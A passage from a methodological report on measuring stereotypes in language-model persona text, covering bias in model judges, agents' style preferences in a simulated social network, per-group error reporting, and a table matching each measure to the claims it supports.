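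More seriously, the judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect. A judge that associates Asian characters with deference may not rate one who always gives way as exaggerated. Using a judge from another company may not help, because all three models in the companion audit, from different developers, rated Asian men as 5 to 12 points more submissive than White men on a scale from 16 to 80. Several judges could therefore agree because they share a stereotype.

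Judges may also react to writing style. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated social network, agents running gpt-oss-20b commented on posts by other gpt-oss-20b agents 44% more often than random mixing would predict. Agents running the other four models also favoured those posts, and agents running Magistral-Small commented less than expected on each other's posts, so a preference for their own model's writing doesn't fully explain the result. Commenting is a different task from judging, but a judge that responds to style in the same way could give two models different scores for equally stereotyped texts.

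A researcher can test a judge on texts that members of each group have already labelled, and should report its errors separately for each group. Suppose the test contains 100 ordinary texts and 100 caricatures, with half of each about men and half about Asian women. The judge labels all the ordinary texts correctly, but misses 5 caricatures of men and 20 of Asian women. Its overall accuracy is about 88%, even though it misses 40% of the caricatures of Asian women.

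### What each measure supports

| Measure | Comparison point | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words | Texts about a chosen default group | The model uses these words more for this group | The words are stereotypes, or a longer list means more stereotyping | Prior, sample size, size of each difference, example sentences |
| Stereotype lexicon | A published word list | The model uses listed words at a certain rate | A low rate means no stereotypes | The list, and rates for other groups and for people |
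| Individuation score | Default-persona text | A classifier can tell the persona from the default | The persona is a caricature, or its texts are all alike | Chance level, margin of error, score without labels |
| Exaggeration score | Default-persona text (0) and default-topic text (1) | The text moves towards the model's own portrayal of the group | The text exaggerates real people, or a low score means no stereotypes | Seed words, distance between end points, spread of scores |
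| Gap ratio | Survey answers from real groups | The model widens, narrows or reverses a real difference | The model describes each group accurately | Original figures, sampling error, each group's *γ* |
| Mean pairwise distance | Other texts for the same group | The group's texts vary more or less than another group's | The variety is realistic | Human baseline, and rates of gibberish and refusals |
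| Coverage, uniformity and complexity | Questionnaire answers from real people | The personas span the human range, or cluster within it | Each persona is believable | All three figures, and the same figures for a second human sample |
| Reader ratings | The readers' own expectations | These readers find the text stereotyped | The whole group would agree | Who the readers were, which labels they saw, how far they disagreed |
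| Model judge | Labels from members of the group | The judge agrees with those members at a certain rate | The judge is unbiased | Misses and false alarms for each group |
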